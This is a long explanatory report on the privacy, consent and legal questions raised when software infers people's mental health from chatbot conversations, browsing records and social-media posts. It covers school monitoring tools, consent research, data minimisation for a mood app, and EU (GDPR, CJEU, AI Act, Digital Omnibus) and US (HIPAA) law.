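In July 2026, Meta began alerting parents who use Instagram's supervision tools if their teenager's conversation with its assistant, Meta AI, suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm. A dedicated AI system flags the conversation, and a person reviews it before the alert goes out. Meta alerts the parent even when the teenager's intent is unclear, and accepts that some alerts will be unnecessary. The alerts started in the US, UK, Australia and Canada, and Meta planned to offer them worldwide by the end of the year.

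Meta is also building a way to contact emergency services when an adult's or teenager's conversation with its AI assistant suggests an imminent risk of suicide. Users may believe that nobody else reads these conversations, whereas a Facebook post has at least some audience.

### How well documented the harms are

Exposure of students' private information to school staff and families is well documented, and that information can be unrelated to the risk the software was meant to detect. The Vancouver screenshots potentially revealed to school officials that at least six students were gay or transgender or were struggling with their gender identity. In Durham, North Carolina, an LGBTQ+ advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family. The board voted to stop using Gaggle in 2023.

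Parents can also do the monitoring themselves. *Exploring Parents' Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts* describes subscription apps that read a child's text messages, searches and social media and alert the parent to content related to suicide. A parent may well have a good reason to know, but if the parent is abusive, the alert could go to the person causing the child's distress. The fear that such systems could expose people to their employers is plausible, but no case here supports it.

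**Unwanted intervention.** In Polk County, Florida, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. These led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts, under a state law that lets the authorities hold people for psychiatric examination. Some of the hospitalised students may have been in real danger, but the figures don't show how many. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that a great many children remember such examinations as traumatic.

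The decision to alert police can be made far from where they respond. *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance* describes a Facebook employee in Texas who reportedly alerted police in the Indian state of Maharashtra to a young man's suicide note in 2018. It adds that in some cases such technology appears to have led police to detain people for psychiatric treatment. A police visit may be far better than nothing for someone about to attempt suicide, but it can frighten and even endanger someone who was joking or quoting a song.

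**Avoiding searches for help.** Several people have described avoiding searches for help because of monitoring, but the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Zoe Reiland, a student in Oklahoma, stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her periods, after learning that her school used the monitoring software Gaggle. A counsellor in Vancouver said that students find workarounds once they know the software is flagging them. Critics of Samaritans Radar had predicted the same change on Twitter. This evidence doesn't show how many people stop looking for help, or how many of them find it elsewhere.

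This harm could also reduce the software's benefit. If the students most worried about being noticed are the first to switch to a private phone, the software will detect fewer of the searches it was bought to find.

The evidence that these estimates lead to unequal treatment is partly indirect. Models can work worse for one group than another, as the Facebook study of Black and White Americans found, and the people who respond to alerts can add their own bias. The American Academy of Pediatrics warns that students of colour already face more school discipline, so alerts may bring them into contact with the police, and that LGBTQ+ students may be forced to disclose their identity. These warnings are reasonable, but to test them, schools would have to publish what happened after each alert, by group. The Quebec dispute is a rare case in which someone reported losing money because of a conclusion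 about their mental health, and the insurer contested that account.

**Manipulation.** An advertiser could use signs of low mood to sell someone a loan, a gamble or a useless cure when they are least able to resist. Datamasters sold lists that let buyers find people by health condition for a few cents each, as well as lists of older people and of homeowners with expensive mortgages. The lists created an opportunity for manipulation, but showing that it happened would require evidence that an advertiser picked people because they were depressed and that this changed what they bought. Such evidence is hard to get from outside because the advertiser, broker and platform hold the records, and the person targeted sees only an advertisement.

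## Consent and data minimisation

When someone installs a discount-code browser extension and accepts its request to read every page they open, its maker could describe that as consent. Whether that consent is valid depends on what the person understood and whether they could refuse or change their mind. Even with valid consent, data minimisation allows the company to collect and keep only the data its stated purpose requires.

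### Four conditions for consent

The American Psychological Association defines informed consent as agreement based on participants' understanding of a project's methods and goals, according to *Automating dynamic consent decisions for the processing of social media data* (2019). Meaningful consent must also cover a specific use, and the person must be free to refuse and able to withdraw later. Passive inference makes each of these conditions harder to meet.

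The woman knew that the extension would read web addresses. For her consent to be informed, she would also have to know that a program can infer from addresses and visit times that she is probably depressed, and people are poor at predicting such inferences. The extension's maker may not be able to tell her what will be inferred, because it could collect her records this year and run them through a model that doesn't exist yet.

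A vague purpose makes specific consent difficult because it leaves room for any later use. Roque and Felt (2025), in *Acceptability of Active and Passive Data Collection Methods for Mobile Health Research*, asked 1,489 American adults how they would feel about different uses of data they had given to a study. Most were comfortable with researchers using the data for the study's original purpose and to develop treatments. They were mostly uncomfortable with researchers keeping it indefinitely for purposes unknown today.

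Students and employees can seldom refuse freely. To avoid monitoring, a student whose school scans everything on the school laptop may have to give up the laptop, and an employee may have to give up the job. Pavarini, Lyreskog and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Tomorrow*, recommend that schools ask students for explicit consent to tracking and let them withdraw without repercussions. The software would then miss students who decline, perhaps including some who are at risk. A school may be able to justify compulsory monitoring for that reason, but it can't claim that its students consented.

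Low mood may also affect consent. Depression can make it hard to concentrate on a long notice, and someone desperate for help may agree to anything that seems to offer it. But there is little evidence that people with a history of mental illness are careless about their data. Ford, Curlewis and colleagues (2019), in *Public Opinions on Using Social Media Content to Identify Users With Depression*, surveyed 183 British social-media users. About 41% of those who had experienced depression would let software analyse their Facebook posts for signs of it, compared with 52.5% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Dekel, Marchant and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Views of Young People*, surveyed 1,765 people aged 16 to 24 and found that those with and without a history of self-harm gave broadly similar answers. Both surveys asked about past experience, so they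 are weak evidence of how people decide during a depressive episode.

People usually consent once, but the monitoring continues. Someone may install a mood tracker in a good month and forget about it by the time they become ill, when the records reveal most. To withdraw fully, they have to remember the software, stop it, and get the operator to delete both the records and the estimates of their mental health. About 70% of Roque and Felt's respondents expected to be able to delete everything they had contributed to a study. In practice, participants often have to contact the research team, which removes the data by hand. Even then, any model trained on the data stays the same unless somebody retrains it.

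People cannot consent on behalf of others who appear in their records. If someone posts that Ana is home from hospital, Ana has not agreed to have that information analysed. Nearly a quarter of the inferences that Radway and colleagues collected with their PRIVA-SEE app concerned "the user or someone close to them". Asking everyone mentioned in a person's posts for consent would be impractical, and it would also reveal to them that the person is being analysed. The operator can at least avoid storing or inferring anything about these other people.

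### Showing people what an app can infer

Radway and colleagues tested whether people become less willing to share data once they see what software can infer from it. They recruited 465 American adults through Prolific, a website for research studies, and paid each $15 for about half an hour. The study's software, PRIVA-SEE, could read ten photos, up to 5,000 contacts, up to 5,000 calendar entries and reminders, and the phone's current location. It had no access to browsing history or social-media accounts, although some of the photos were screenshots of posts and messages. Participants had to grant at least partial access to every kind of data. The system then showed each person the five draft guesses that seemed most sensitive, specific and accurate.

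Participants rated 48.8% of PRIVA-SEE's guesses accurate, 16.7% somewhat accurate, 3.6% neither, 13.1% somewhat inaccurate and 17.8% extremely inaccurate. The paper compares this with a finding that major data brokers were right about people's gender and age bracket 24.4% of the time. The comparison favours PRIVA-SEE, which chose what to guess, while the brokers were judged on the same facts about everyone. A guess about "you or someone close to you" is also easier to get right. However, Radway and colleagues had little data and computing power, and they expect a large company to do better.

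Only 61 of the guesses, or 2.6%, concerned mental health, and another 8.5% concerned medical conditions. In one case the model correctly inferred that a participant had ADHD and took Concerta for it, from a calendar entry celebrating two months on the drug. Other guesses came from counselling appointments or a screenshot of a conversation about obsessive-compulsive disorder. In these examples the software mostly read what the phone's owner had already written down. The study is therefore good evidence of what a permission exposes, but it doesn't show that a phone can reveal depression its owner has never recorded.

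Participants were comfortable with 66% of the accurate guesses but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. When an accurate guess made them uncomfortable, they usually said the subject was private. One participant, responding to a guess about addiction recovery, worried about exposing friends who were in recovery.

Before and after using the app, participants rated how comfortable they would be giving a social-media app each kind of data. Comfort fell for every kind. For a participant with average reactions to the guesses, the published coefficients imply that the odds of giving a higher rating fell by about 68% for photos, 56% for the calendar, 52% for location and 40% for contacts, which people were already reluctant to share. The fall was largest among those who disliked the guesses. Radway and colleagues also report a larger fall among people who found the guesses accurate, but the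 evidence is weak because the margin of error for photos, calendar and location included no effect.

When asked afterwards, 52% of participants wrote that they would change which permissions they grant, while 28% wrote that they would not, though a quarter of that group were already careful. Thirteen people said they had become more willing to share. The study had no comparison group, and participants answered both sets of questions in one session, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. It also measured intentions, which people often abandon when an app they like asks for access.

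Apple, unlike Android, makes developers give a reason for each permission request, but the reasons tend to describe only benefits. Radway and colleagues want both systems to require a reason and to show the likely loss of privacy, for example that an app with location access can probably work out where its user lives and works. They also want phones to warn people about sensitive new items, such as a photo of a medical bill, and to log which photos an app opened. Apple's log shows only that the app opened the photo library.

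Another proposal is for model providers to ban the use of their models for invasive inferences. Google's policy, for instance, forbids handling personal data without legally required consent, but an app like PRIVA-SEE already has consent to read the raw data.

The study's most useful suggestion is to ask for permission to read data separately from permission to infer sensitive traits from it, ideally after showing people a preview of the inferences. The discount-code extension, for example, would also have to ask, "May we estimate your mental health from the pages you visit?" The separate question is worth asking because few shoppers would say yes. But the study did not test any of these screens. Participants changed their minds after seeing guesses about themselves, and a general warning may have much less effect, especially after people have dismissed it many times.

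### Whether public posts need permission

Others besides Samaritans have argued that software may analyse posts because they are public. Mikal, Hurst and Conway (2016), in *Ethical issues in using Twitter for population-level depression monitoring*, often heard this argument in five focus groups with 26 American Twitter users, 16 of whom had a diagnosis of depression. Many participants thought that people who post publicly, when they could use privacy settings, have accepted that others may analyse their words. Another argument for not seeking consent is practical, as a study may cover many thousands of accounts and asking each owner may be impossible.

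However, the same discussions showed that this implied consent was often based on misunderstandings. Some participants thought nobody could access their old tweets because they had deleted them or because Twitter's page would not scroll back that far. Others felt safe because they had few followers. Many did not know that software could search and analyse posts in bulk. Participants also did not accept Twitter's terms as notice of such use, and one called them "a wall of text that no one ever reads".

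The main alternative is the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) explains that the theory divides social life into domains such as healthcare, education and commerce, each with its own purposes and norms about who may pass what information to whom. Sharing information can violate these norms even when the information is public. If the woman posts that she hasn't slept for a week, her friends may read it and bring her dinner. A company that scores a year of such posts and sells the result to an insurer uses her words for a purpose and an audience she never had in mind.

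*Web Privacy based on Contextual Integrity* (2024) applies the theory of contextual integrity to browsing. People visit health websites to get better, so a tracker that follows them from one health site to another to build a marketing profile breaks the norms of that setting. The paper also argues that consent notices can't fix this, because the data flows are too complicated for one person to follow.

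*Countering Privacy Nihilism* acknowledges that inference is difficult for this theory to handle. A norm that protects symptoms and diagnoses does not obviously cover a search for discount codes at three in the morning. One answer is to treat an estimate of someone's mental health as new health information and ask whether the company may create and share it, whatever norms apply to the raw records.

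A second difficulty is that a "norm" can mean what people usually do or what they ought to do. If it only means what is usual, companies could make monitoring acceptable by doing it for long enough. *Evaluating the Feasibility of Web-Monitoring Methodology*, a pilot study in which people agreed to let researchers log their browsing, gives a small sign of this. Some participants who were comfortable with the software said they were already used to something similar at work.

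The argument that posts are already public is strongest when they are used for population statistics. Most of Mikal and colleagues' participants accepted the use of tweets to estimate how common depression is in a population, provided that the data was anonymous and grouped. They were divided over software that identifies individuals. One woman with a history of depression thought that being told by an algorithm that she seemed low might make her feel worse. Others liked the idea of a therapist using such software, with the patient's permission, between appointments. It seems reasonable to require consent before software labels a particular person, because the label is information the person never posted.

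### What people say they would accept

Ford and colleagues asked people about a fairly benign use, in which software would find Facebook users who seem depressed so that charities could advertise support to them. Of those who answered, 60% supported the idea in general and 44% would consent to having their own posts analysed, but only 15% would be comfortable with this without their explicit consent. Respondents worried about companies selling the results, about insurance and credit ratings, and about software misreading dark humour. They were less comfortable with a person checking their posts for signs of depression than with a program doing so, though both scored below neutral for comfort.

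Charities helped to advertise the survey, so 62% of respondents had experienced symptoms serious enough to consider seeking help. These are the people such advertisements are meant to reach, but they don't represent all users. News that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook data also broke while the survey was open, which probably lowered trust.

Younger people have similar reservations. When Dekel and colleagues asked how respondents would feel about researchers using their social-media posts, 39% answered negatively and 33% would agree only on certain conditions. Some considered their posts more personal than their medical records. One respondent had made their accounts public "by choice" and did not mind, while another pointed out that anyone could search for a caption and find its author.

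Pavarini and colleagues had 7,337 British 16- to 18-year-olds play an online game in which the player's doctor sends a letter warning of a risk of depression. About half would sign up to a service that tracked their mental health through their online activity. When a social-media platform sent the warning, 31% chose to stop the notifications, refuse tracking and delete their history, and only 15% offered more data to improve the predictions. Forty-four percent considered it a breach of privacy when the doctor told the school without asking.

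Some people may not want to receive an estimate at all. In the game, about 62% of players chose responses suggesting that the warning would damage their confidence about their exams. An app should therefore ask separately whether it may make an estimate and whether the user wants to see it.

These answers date from 2018 to early 2020, before chatbots made people more familiar with what software can infer. People were still reluctant in later research. Of the kinds of stored data that Roque and Felt listed, respondents were least willing to give researchers an export of their Google searches or a record of their keystrokes. Since 83% of these respondents had taken part in research before, the general public may be more reluctant. *Service Users' Views on Digital Remote Monitoring for Psychosis*, a British survey, found that fewer than half of respondents accepted passive sensing, though more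 accepted it than rejected it.

In contrast, 16 of the 17 people who completed the web-monitoring pilot and its follow-up survey were comfortable with the idea of such software. They had volunteered for it, knew what it did and could expect it to stop after 30 days. The one uncomfortable participant would have preferred to use a separate tablet. Their answers suggest that people who choose monitoring can find it acceptable, but the survey doesn't show how many others would choose it.

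Surveys can help an operator design a fair consent request, but they can't replace one. Even if 90% of users were happy for software to estimate their mood, the other 10% would not have agreed. Some might also change their behaviour, like the participant in *Understanding Public Attitudes Toward Researchers Using Social Media* who would not have used social media at all had they known researchers were trawling the posts. No single consent form suits everybody. In *Perspectives on Health Data Sharing Among Patients*, focus groups did not agree on how to manage consent, but they regarded mental illness as highly sensitive and wanted control over who receives which information.

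### A mood app, field by field

Suppose a user knowingly installs an app that detects when they are staying up later than usual and offers them the PHQ-9. The app's maker could record everything the browser shows, but the app needs very little of that data for this purpose.

| Field | Does the app need it? | How long should it keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Full web address | Only to extract the domain | Discard at once |
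| Text of searches | No | Never record |
| Domain | Only to look up the category | Discard at once |
| Category | Only to ignore a video left playing | Until the next morning |
| Time of visit | Only whether it was between midnight and 6 a.m. | Until the next morning |
| Duration | Yes, added up into one total per night | About eight weeks |
| Text of posts | No | Never record |
| The estimate | Only to decide whether to offer the questionnaire | Discard after the decision |

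This replaces two months of browsing records with 56 numbers. Anyone who stole the numbers would learn that somebody was awake late, but not which ward she works on or which drug she looked up.

Which fields the table counts as necessary depends on the app's narrow purpose. If the maker had described the app as "helping you understand your wellbeing", nearly every field would seem necessary, so the purpose needs as much scrutiny as the fields.

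Search text is the hardest data for an app to do without, because an immediate helpline message could matter a great deal to someone searching for ways to end their life. The app could check each search against a short list of phrases on the user's device, show the message and store nothing. But this check is a second purpose with its own risk of false alarms, and the app should ask for permission separately. It should also ask separately before scoring the mood of posts, which would involve reading what they reveal about friends.

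A data field can be informative without being worth collecting. For example, a mood app could measure time spent on adult content, as Wang and colleagues did, but it would have to log its users' sexual interests to get a weak clue about their health.

Eight weeks of nightly totals let the app compare users with their own past. It could instead store only a running average and update it each morning:

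new average = 0.95 × old average + 0.05 × last night's minutes

A tool that kept only an average would need no history, but it couldn't remove a particular week from that average, and 44% of Roque and Felt's respondents expected to be able to delete data from a particular moment. Separate nightly totals take up more space and reveal slightly more, but they let the user delete a particular period.

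The estimate may be the riskiest item to keep. The app can compare this week's night-time activity with that of earlier weeks, decide whether to offer the questionnaire and then delete the estimate. It would keep only the date of the offer, so that it doesn't ask again the next day. Users who want a record to show their doctor can choose to save their questionnaire answers, which are more reliable than the app's estimate.

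Minimisation doesn't correct a wrong inference. The woman on night shifts would still trigger the offer unless the app asked whether she works nights, which is far less intrusive than reading her rota. The maker should also consider whether the app needs to monitor anyone, since a fortnightly reminder to fill in the PHQ-9 would collect no browsing data. Monitoring is justified only if it reaches people who would ignore the reminder, and the maker should have evidence that it does.

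### What researchers do

Tobias Salz of MIT leads a study of depression and anxiety at MIT and Stanford that uses a browser extension to collect data about participants' web use. The privacy policy for Audacious Software's *Search Extension*, last revised in January 2024, meets several of the conditions above. The extension is for adults only, its purpose is clear, and participants receive an informed consent form when they enrol. Each participant has a study number, and the data goes to a server that the research staff control.

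The policy is less clear about minimisation. It describes the data only as information about "your browser usage and surroundings", without listing fields, so a reader can't tell whether it includes full web addresses. It gives no period for keeping the data and refers to the consent form for details. When the extension fails, error logs may include the participant's IP address and device name, which could help identify the person behind a study number. The researchers may change the policy with immediate effect by posting a new version, and they advise users to check the page from time to time. The consent form may well settle some of these points.

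Researchers who collect public posts usually don't use consent forms. Drawing on their own mental-health studies, Benton, Coppersmith and Dredze (2017), in *Ethical Research Protocols for Social Media Health Research*, advise getting informed consent where possible, but accept that researchers cannot get it from millions of accounts. For those studies, they suggest publicly stating what data the researchers collect, how they protect it and what they will analyse, and letting people opt out by giving their account name. This makes researchers more accountable, but it is a weak substitute for consent because people can opt out only if they know about the study.

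They advise researchers to treat a label such as "probably depressed" as sensitive even when every post behind it is public, and to store labels apart from posts, linked only by an anonymous number. Researchers should also remove usernames, and paraphrase posts in publications, because anyone can paste an exact quotation into a search engine and find its author. They should be wary of linking accounts across sites, because someone may use their real name on Twitter and a pseudonym on a mental-health forum, and connecting the two could expose their illness.

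Ethics committees don't settle all of this. American rules exempt some research on public data from full review, and the anonymous reviewers of Benton and colleagues' paper disagreed about when the exemption applies. One thought a dataset with account names might not qualify, while another thought health research using only public posts didn't count as human-subjects research at all. Norval and Henderson (2017) argue in *Contextual Consent* that social-media studies, particularly in health research, often fail to meet the conditions of informed consent, and they call for new and usable ways of asking for it. Only 19 of the 203 papers that Goswami and colleagues reviewed addressed privacy in how researchers collect and use data.

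Benton and colleagues are stricter about research that changes what people experience. Their example is a 2014 study in which researchers altered the emotional content of Facebook users' news feeds and measured the effect on the users' emotions. The researchers did not obtain informed consent agreements, and the journal later published an expression of concern. A company that makes the same kind of change to its product without publishing a study may never have to explain it to an ethics committee or a journal.

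## What the law protects in Europe and the United States

In the European Union, an ordinary browsing record counts as health data if someone could infer something about a person's health from it. In the United States, protection depends mostly on other factors, such as who holds the record, what that company promised, and which state the person lives in. The same record can therefore have strong protection in Ireland, moderate protection in Washington State, and very little in a state without its own privacy law.

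### Health data under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, defines health data as personal data about someone's physical or mental health that reveals their health status. Article 9 bans companies from using health data and other "special categories" of data, such as religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. For a company that estimates people's moods, the realistic exception is explicit consent. Other exceptions cover medical care, research with safeguards, and data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves.

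A company has more freedom with ordinary personal data, which it can sometimes use without asking for consent if its "legitimate interest" outweighs the interests of the people concerned. Whether the maker of the discount-code extension has to ask before using the log therefore depends largely on whether the log is ordinary or special category data.

Article 5 applies to both kinds of data. It requires purpose limitation, data minimisation and accuracy. A company could respond to a complaint about a wrong label by saying that it recorded only a probability.

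Article 35 of the GDPR requires a company to assess the risks in writing before it starts any processing likely to put people at high risk, such as large-scale use of special category data. But the company initially decides for itself whether it holds such data, so one that regards its browsing log as a list of shopping visits may never write the assessment.

### How the Court of Justice treats inferences

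The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which has the final say on the GDPR's meaning, has read "health data" and the other special categories broadly. This reading dates from a Lithuanian case, *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022, C-184/20). The head of a publicly funded organisation had refused to file a declaration of private interests, which a state ethics commission would have put online. The declaration included the name of the person's spouse or partner. The court ruled that publishing this name could reveal the person's sexual orientation, and therefore counted as processing special category data. The law firm Pinsent Masons summarises the test as whether data can reveal a sensitive fact through an "intellectual processing operation" such as comparison or deduction.

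The court applied the same test to health in 2024, in case C-21/23. A competitor had sued a German pharmacist over the handling of customers' data in sales of medicines through Amazon's marketplace. Only pharmacies may sell these medicines, though not all of them needed a prescription. According to Härting's *the handling of sensitive data in online shops*, a German law firm's account, the judges held that an order is health data if somebody can infer the customer's state of health from it "by means of a mental combination or deduction". The customer may be buying for a relative, but the judges held that a certain degree of probability is enough. This matters here because a mental-health estimate is never more than a probability.

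Case C-252/21 is the most relevant to browsing records. Germany's competition authority had objected to Meta using cookies and embedded buttons to collect data about its users on other companies' websites and linking this data to their Facebook accounts. The CJEU (2023) ruled that this counts as processing special category data when the sites relate to a sensitive subject and the processing can reveal sensitive information. This applies whether the information is about the user or somebody else, so someone else's browsing log that reveals Ana's hospital stay can be health data about Ana.

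Under the judgment, the ban applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to learn it. A woman whom software wrongly labels as depressed therefore has the same protection under Article 9 as one whom it labels correctly. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary records in bulk and cannot separate them, the ban covers the whole set as soon as it contains one sensitive item.

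On this reading, several lines of the invented woman's log are health data as soon as the extension stores them, before any model runs. The questionnaire result, the search for sertraline and the visit to a counselling service each directly suggest something about her health. Her shop visits and the 41 minutes of rain sounds do not, but they may get the same protection if the extension's maker keeps everything in one file.

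The law is less clear about a log with no such lines, such as one showing only that someone uses their phone a lot between midnight and six. That is a weak clue to depression, and turning it into an estimate takes a trained model rather than one step of reasoning. None of these rulings concerned such a case. If any clue counts, nearly every record of human behaviour is health data, since diet, sleep and typing speed all have some statistical link to illness. A more workable reading is that records become health data when somebody uses them to estimate health. The maker of the extension could hardly argue that its records reveal nothing about her mood while selling a list of people in low mood. The label "probably depressed" is the easiest case, because it is a statement about her mental health, whatever data the software derived it from.

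Some think the court has already gone too far. *Simplification that Delivers* (2026), a report from CIPL, a privacy policy think tank that works with large companies, argues that reading special category data too broadly doesn't protect people better, because it draws limited compliance staff away from the risks that matter. The objection has some merit, since a retailer that treats every order for cough drops as a medical record will put less effort into protecting each one. But it is much weaker when applied to a company that sets out to estimate depression.

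### Public posts and pooled data

A company that scores social-media posts may argue that the author "manifestly made public" the information in them. The CJEU reads this exception narrowly. In C-252/21, it held that visiting a website does not count as making information public. Clicking "Like" or "Share", or entering information on a site, counts only if the person explicitly chose beforehand, with full knowledge of the facts, to show the information to an unlimited number of people. A post shared only with 200 friends fails this test, and a post by someone who never found the privacy settings probably fails it too.

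A post on a deliberately public account may qualify for the exception, but the exception then covers only what the user posted. A user who writes that she hasn't slept for a week has not published the conclusion that she is depressed. Case C-446/21 supports this distinction. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. The judges held that this did not allow Meta to use data about it from other websites and apps to choose advertisements for him. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 4 October 2024, C-446/21, Schrems/Meta*, a lawyer's summary, describes this as a restrictive interpretation of the exception.

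The same ruling limits how much data a company may pool, even where it has a legal ground for advertising. Under the principle of data minimisation, a social network may not combine all the data it holds about a person, from its own service and elsewhere, and use it for targeted advertising without a time limit or any distinction between kinds of data. Such pooling would help a company estimate depression.

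In C-252/21 the judges also limited two alternatives to consent. A company can claim that processing is necessary for its contract with the user only if the processing is "objectively indispensable" to the main service. For example, an extension doesn't need to estimate anyone's mood to find discount codes. A company relying on a legitimate interest must tell users what that interest is, use only the data strictly necessary for it and show that users' rights don't outweigh it.

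### Devices, advertisements and emotions

Three other EU laws apply to particular steps between the record and its use. The oldest is the ePrivacy Directive of 2002, whose Article 5(3) is the reason for cookie banners. It requires consent before anyone stores information on a person's device or reads information already there, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the person asked for. The rule covers all information, personal or not. An app maker therefore needs consent to read page titles from a browser, even if a court later decides that the titles are not health data. The maker of an extension that looks for discount codes can argue that it must read the addresses of shops, but not that it must read the addresses of health sites.

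The Digital Services Act forbids online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, from showing people advertisements based on profiling that uses special category data, even with their consent. Because the Act uses the GDPR's definition of this data, the CJEU's broad reading should carry over, so a social network could not use an inferred low mood to show someone advertisements for sleeping pills. Platforms also may not show children any advertisements based on profiling them. But the ban does not cover small companies or publishers that show advertisements on their own articles. It also covers only advertisements, so using the inferred mood to rank posts would fall outside it.

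The EU's AI Act seems to be the law that deals most directly with software that judges moods. It bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and lists emotion recognition elsewhere as a high-risk use. However, it defines emotion recognition systems as only those that use biometric data, meaning data from the body or its behaviour, such as a face or a voice.

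Text is not biometric data. In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission took the view that the AI Act's ban on emotion inference at work and school is also limited to biometric data, so it covers the analysis of typing rhythm but not, for example, the analysis of written text. A school in the EU therefore may not use a program that infers from a pupil's typing rhythm that she is sad, but the ban does not stop it from using one that infers this from her essay.

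This is only the Commission's interpretation. The ban itself doesn't mention biometric data, and the guidelines don't bind the courts, so a judge could still decide that the ban covers text. The simplification measures that members of the European Parliament approved in June keep the law's main provisions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), so the question is likely to stay open. The GDPR still applies to the school.

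The AI Act also bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way that causes significant harm. The ban might cover an advertiser who uses signs of depression to sell loans, if a court accepted that the depression was a disability, but the distortion and the harm would be hard to prove.

### The Digital Omnibus

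The EU's proposed Digital Omnibus would amend several of these laws at once. An early draft, leaked in November 2025, would have limited special category data to data that "directly reveals" a sensitive trait. The woman's questionnaire score would probably have stayed protected, but her search for "always tired", her visit to a counselling service and most of the data that software uses to estimate depression would probably have lost that protection.

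The Commission removed this change before publishing its proposal on 19 November 2025, so the CJEU's deduction test still stands. Anu Talus, who chairs the European Data Protection Board, a body of EU privacy regulators, was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*).

An exception for sensitive data in AI systems and a change to the definition of personal data remained. EDRi (2026) warned that the AI exception would let sensitive data stay in a system whenever removing it took disproportionate effort, and would weaken protection of both explicit and inferred sensitive data. A month later, in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed a compromise in the Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate, that had dropped the new definition of personal data.

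The Council's later drafts also narrowed the AI exception. The June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (Council of the European Union, 2026), limits it to sensitive data that remains in a training set or model by accident after the developer has tried to filter it out. The developer must remove any such data it finds. If that is technically impossible or would take far too much effort, for example because it would require re-engineering the model, the developer must at least prevent the system from using the data to produce outputs. The exception does not cover sensitive data that people give to a system once it is in use, or cases where the developer needs the sensitive data for its purpose.

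This exception would therefore not help a company building a depression classifier, because the product's purpose is to process health data. It would considerably help a company training a general chatbot on millions of posts, some of them about depression. Anyone who then prompted that chatbot to estimate a stranger's mood would be making a new use of health data and would need their own legal ground.

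EU ambassadors failed to agree on a text for the Digital Omnibus on 7 October 2026 but agreed on one two weeks later. The Council of the European Union announced the agreement in *Council agrees position to simplify data protection, privacy and cyber reporting rules* (2026). The text, Council document 14756/26, is a 179-page mandate for negotiating with Parliament, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it.

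According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the mandate keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data but adds an article on pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes. Stroebele Romero (2026) explains in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that an October draft still allowed pseudonymised data to count as non-personal in the hands of certain recipients. Under that draft, if a buyer could not reasonably identify anyone in a coded browsing log, the GDPR, including its rules on health data, would not apply to that buyer. The June draft included a paragraph about passing such data on to a third party who can identify people. The final wording of that paragraph could matter a great deal for browsing records, because some buyers could match Jumpshot's records against their own.

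Companies could also rely on a legitimate interest to train AI on personal data, and people would have a right to object. Critics call this a blanket permission, and Spain, Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia raised their own objections during the talks.

The Council settled on a closed list of six purposes for which cookies would need no consent. Rijo reports that they include counting a site's audience and measuring advertisements matched only to the page a person is reading, without a profile of that person. A record that a particular browser saw an advertisement for therapy on a page about depression could still reveal something about its user, and Article 9 would then apply to the record even if the cookie needed no consent. After a refusal, a site would have to wait four months before asking again. The Council rejected the Commission's idea of letting people refuse tracking on every site with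 a single browser setting.

The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) adds that the Council wants to make it easier for organisations to deal with "unfounded or excessive" requests from the public. This could affect people who don't know that a company has given them a mental-health label, since asking the company for a copy of their data is one of the few ways to find out. The June draft's main example of abuse is narrow, though. It describes someone who requests their data hoping for a refusal so they can demand compensation.

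Parliament had not adopted a position by late October, and its two lead negotiators disagree. The Estonian social democrat Marina Kaljurand said at a consumer organisation's event that she accepts no compromises on data protection. Aura Salla, of the centre-right EPP group, wants "a real deregulation agenda" (in Stroebele Romero's German report, "eine echte Deregulierungs-Agenda"). They are working through more than 1,500 amendments and aim for a position in February 2027.

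Parliament's starting point is more protective than the Council's. Tar (2026), in *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus*, reports that a draft from the civil liberties committee would delete several of the proposed relaxations of the GDPR and strengthen protection against tracking. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes a joint draft from later that month that largely kept the committee's safeguards. The European Parliament's page on the file, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, notes that consent remains the main condition for accessing data on a user's device. After Parliament votes, it must still negotiate a common text with the Council, so the present law will apply for some time.

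### HIPAA and the Federal Trade Commission

HIPAA, the US federal health-privacy law, protects health information held by health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, the clearing houses that process their claims, and companies working on their behalf. It does not protect all information about a person's health, though many Americans assume it does. If a patient tells her doctor that she scored 14 on the PHQ-9, HIPAA covers the score. If she gets the same score from a quiz on a health website, HIPAA usually doesn't cover it, and the website's owner may be bound only by its own privacy policy.

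HIPAA may not protect browsing data even on a hospital's website. In 2022 the US health department advised hospitals that HIPAA could apply when a tracker combined a visitor's internet address with a visit to a public page about a particular condition. The American Hospital Association sued, and in June 2024 a federal judge in Texas threw out that part of the guidance. The judge reasoned that such a visit doesn't show why the person came, since the visitor might be a patient, a student or a worried friend. In the medicine case, the CJEU protected the data despite similar uncertainty, so the two legal systems reached opposite answers to nearly the same question.

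HIPAA also excludes the records a hospital keeps as an employer. If the hospital that employs the woman logged her late-night searches about her health on its staff network, she would have no HIPAA claim.

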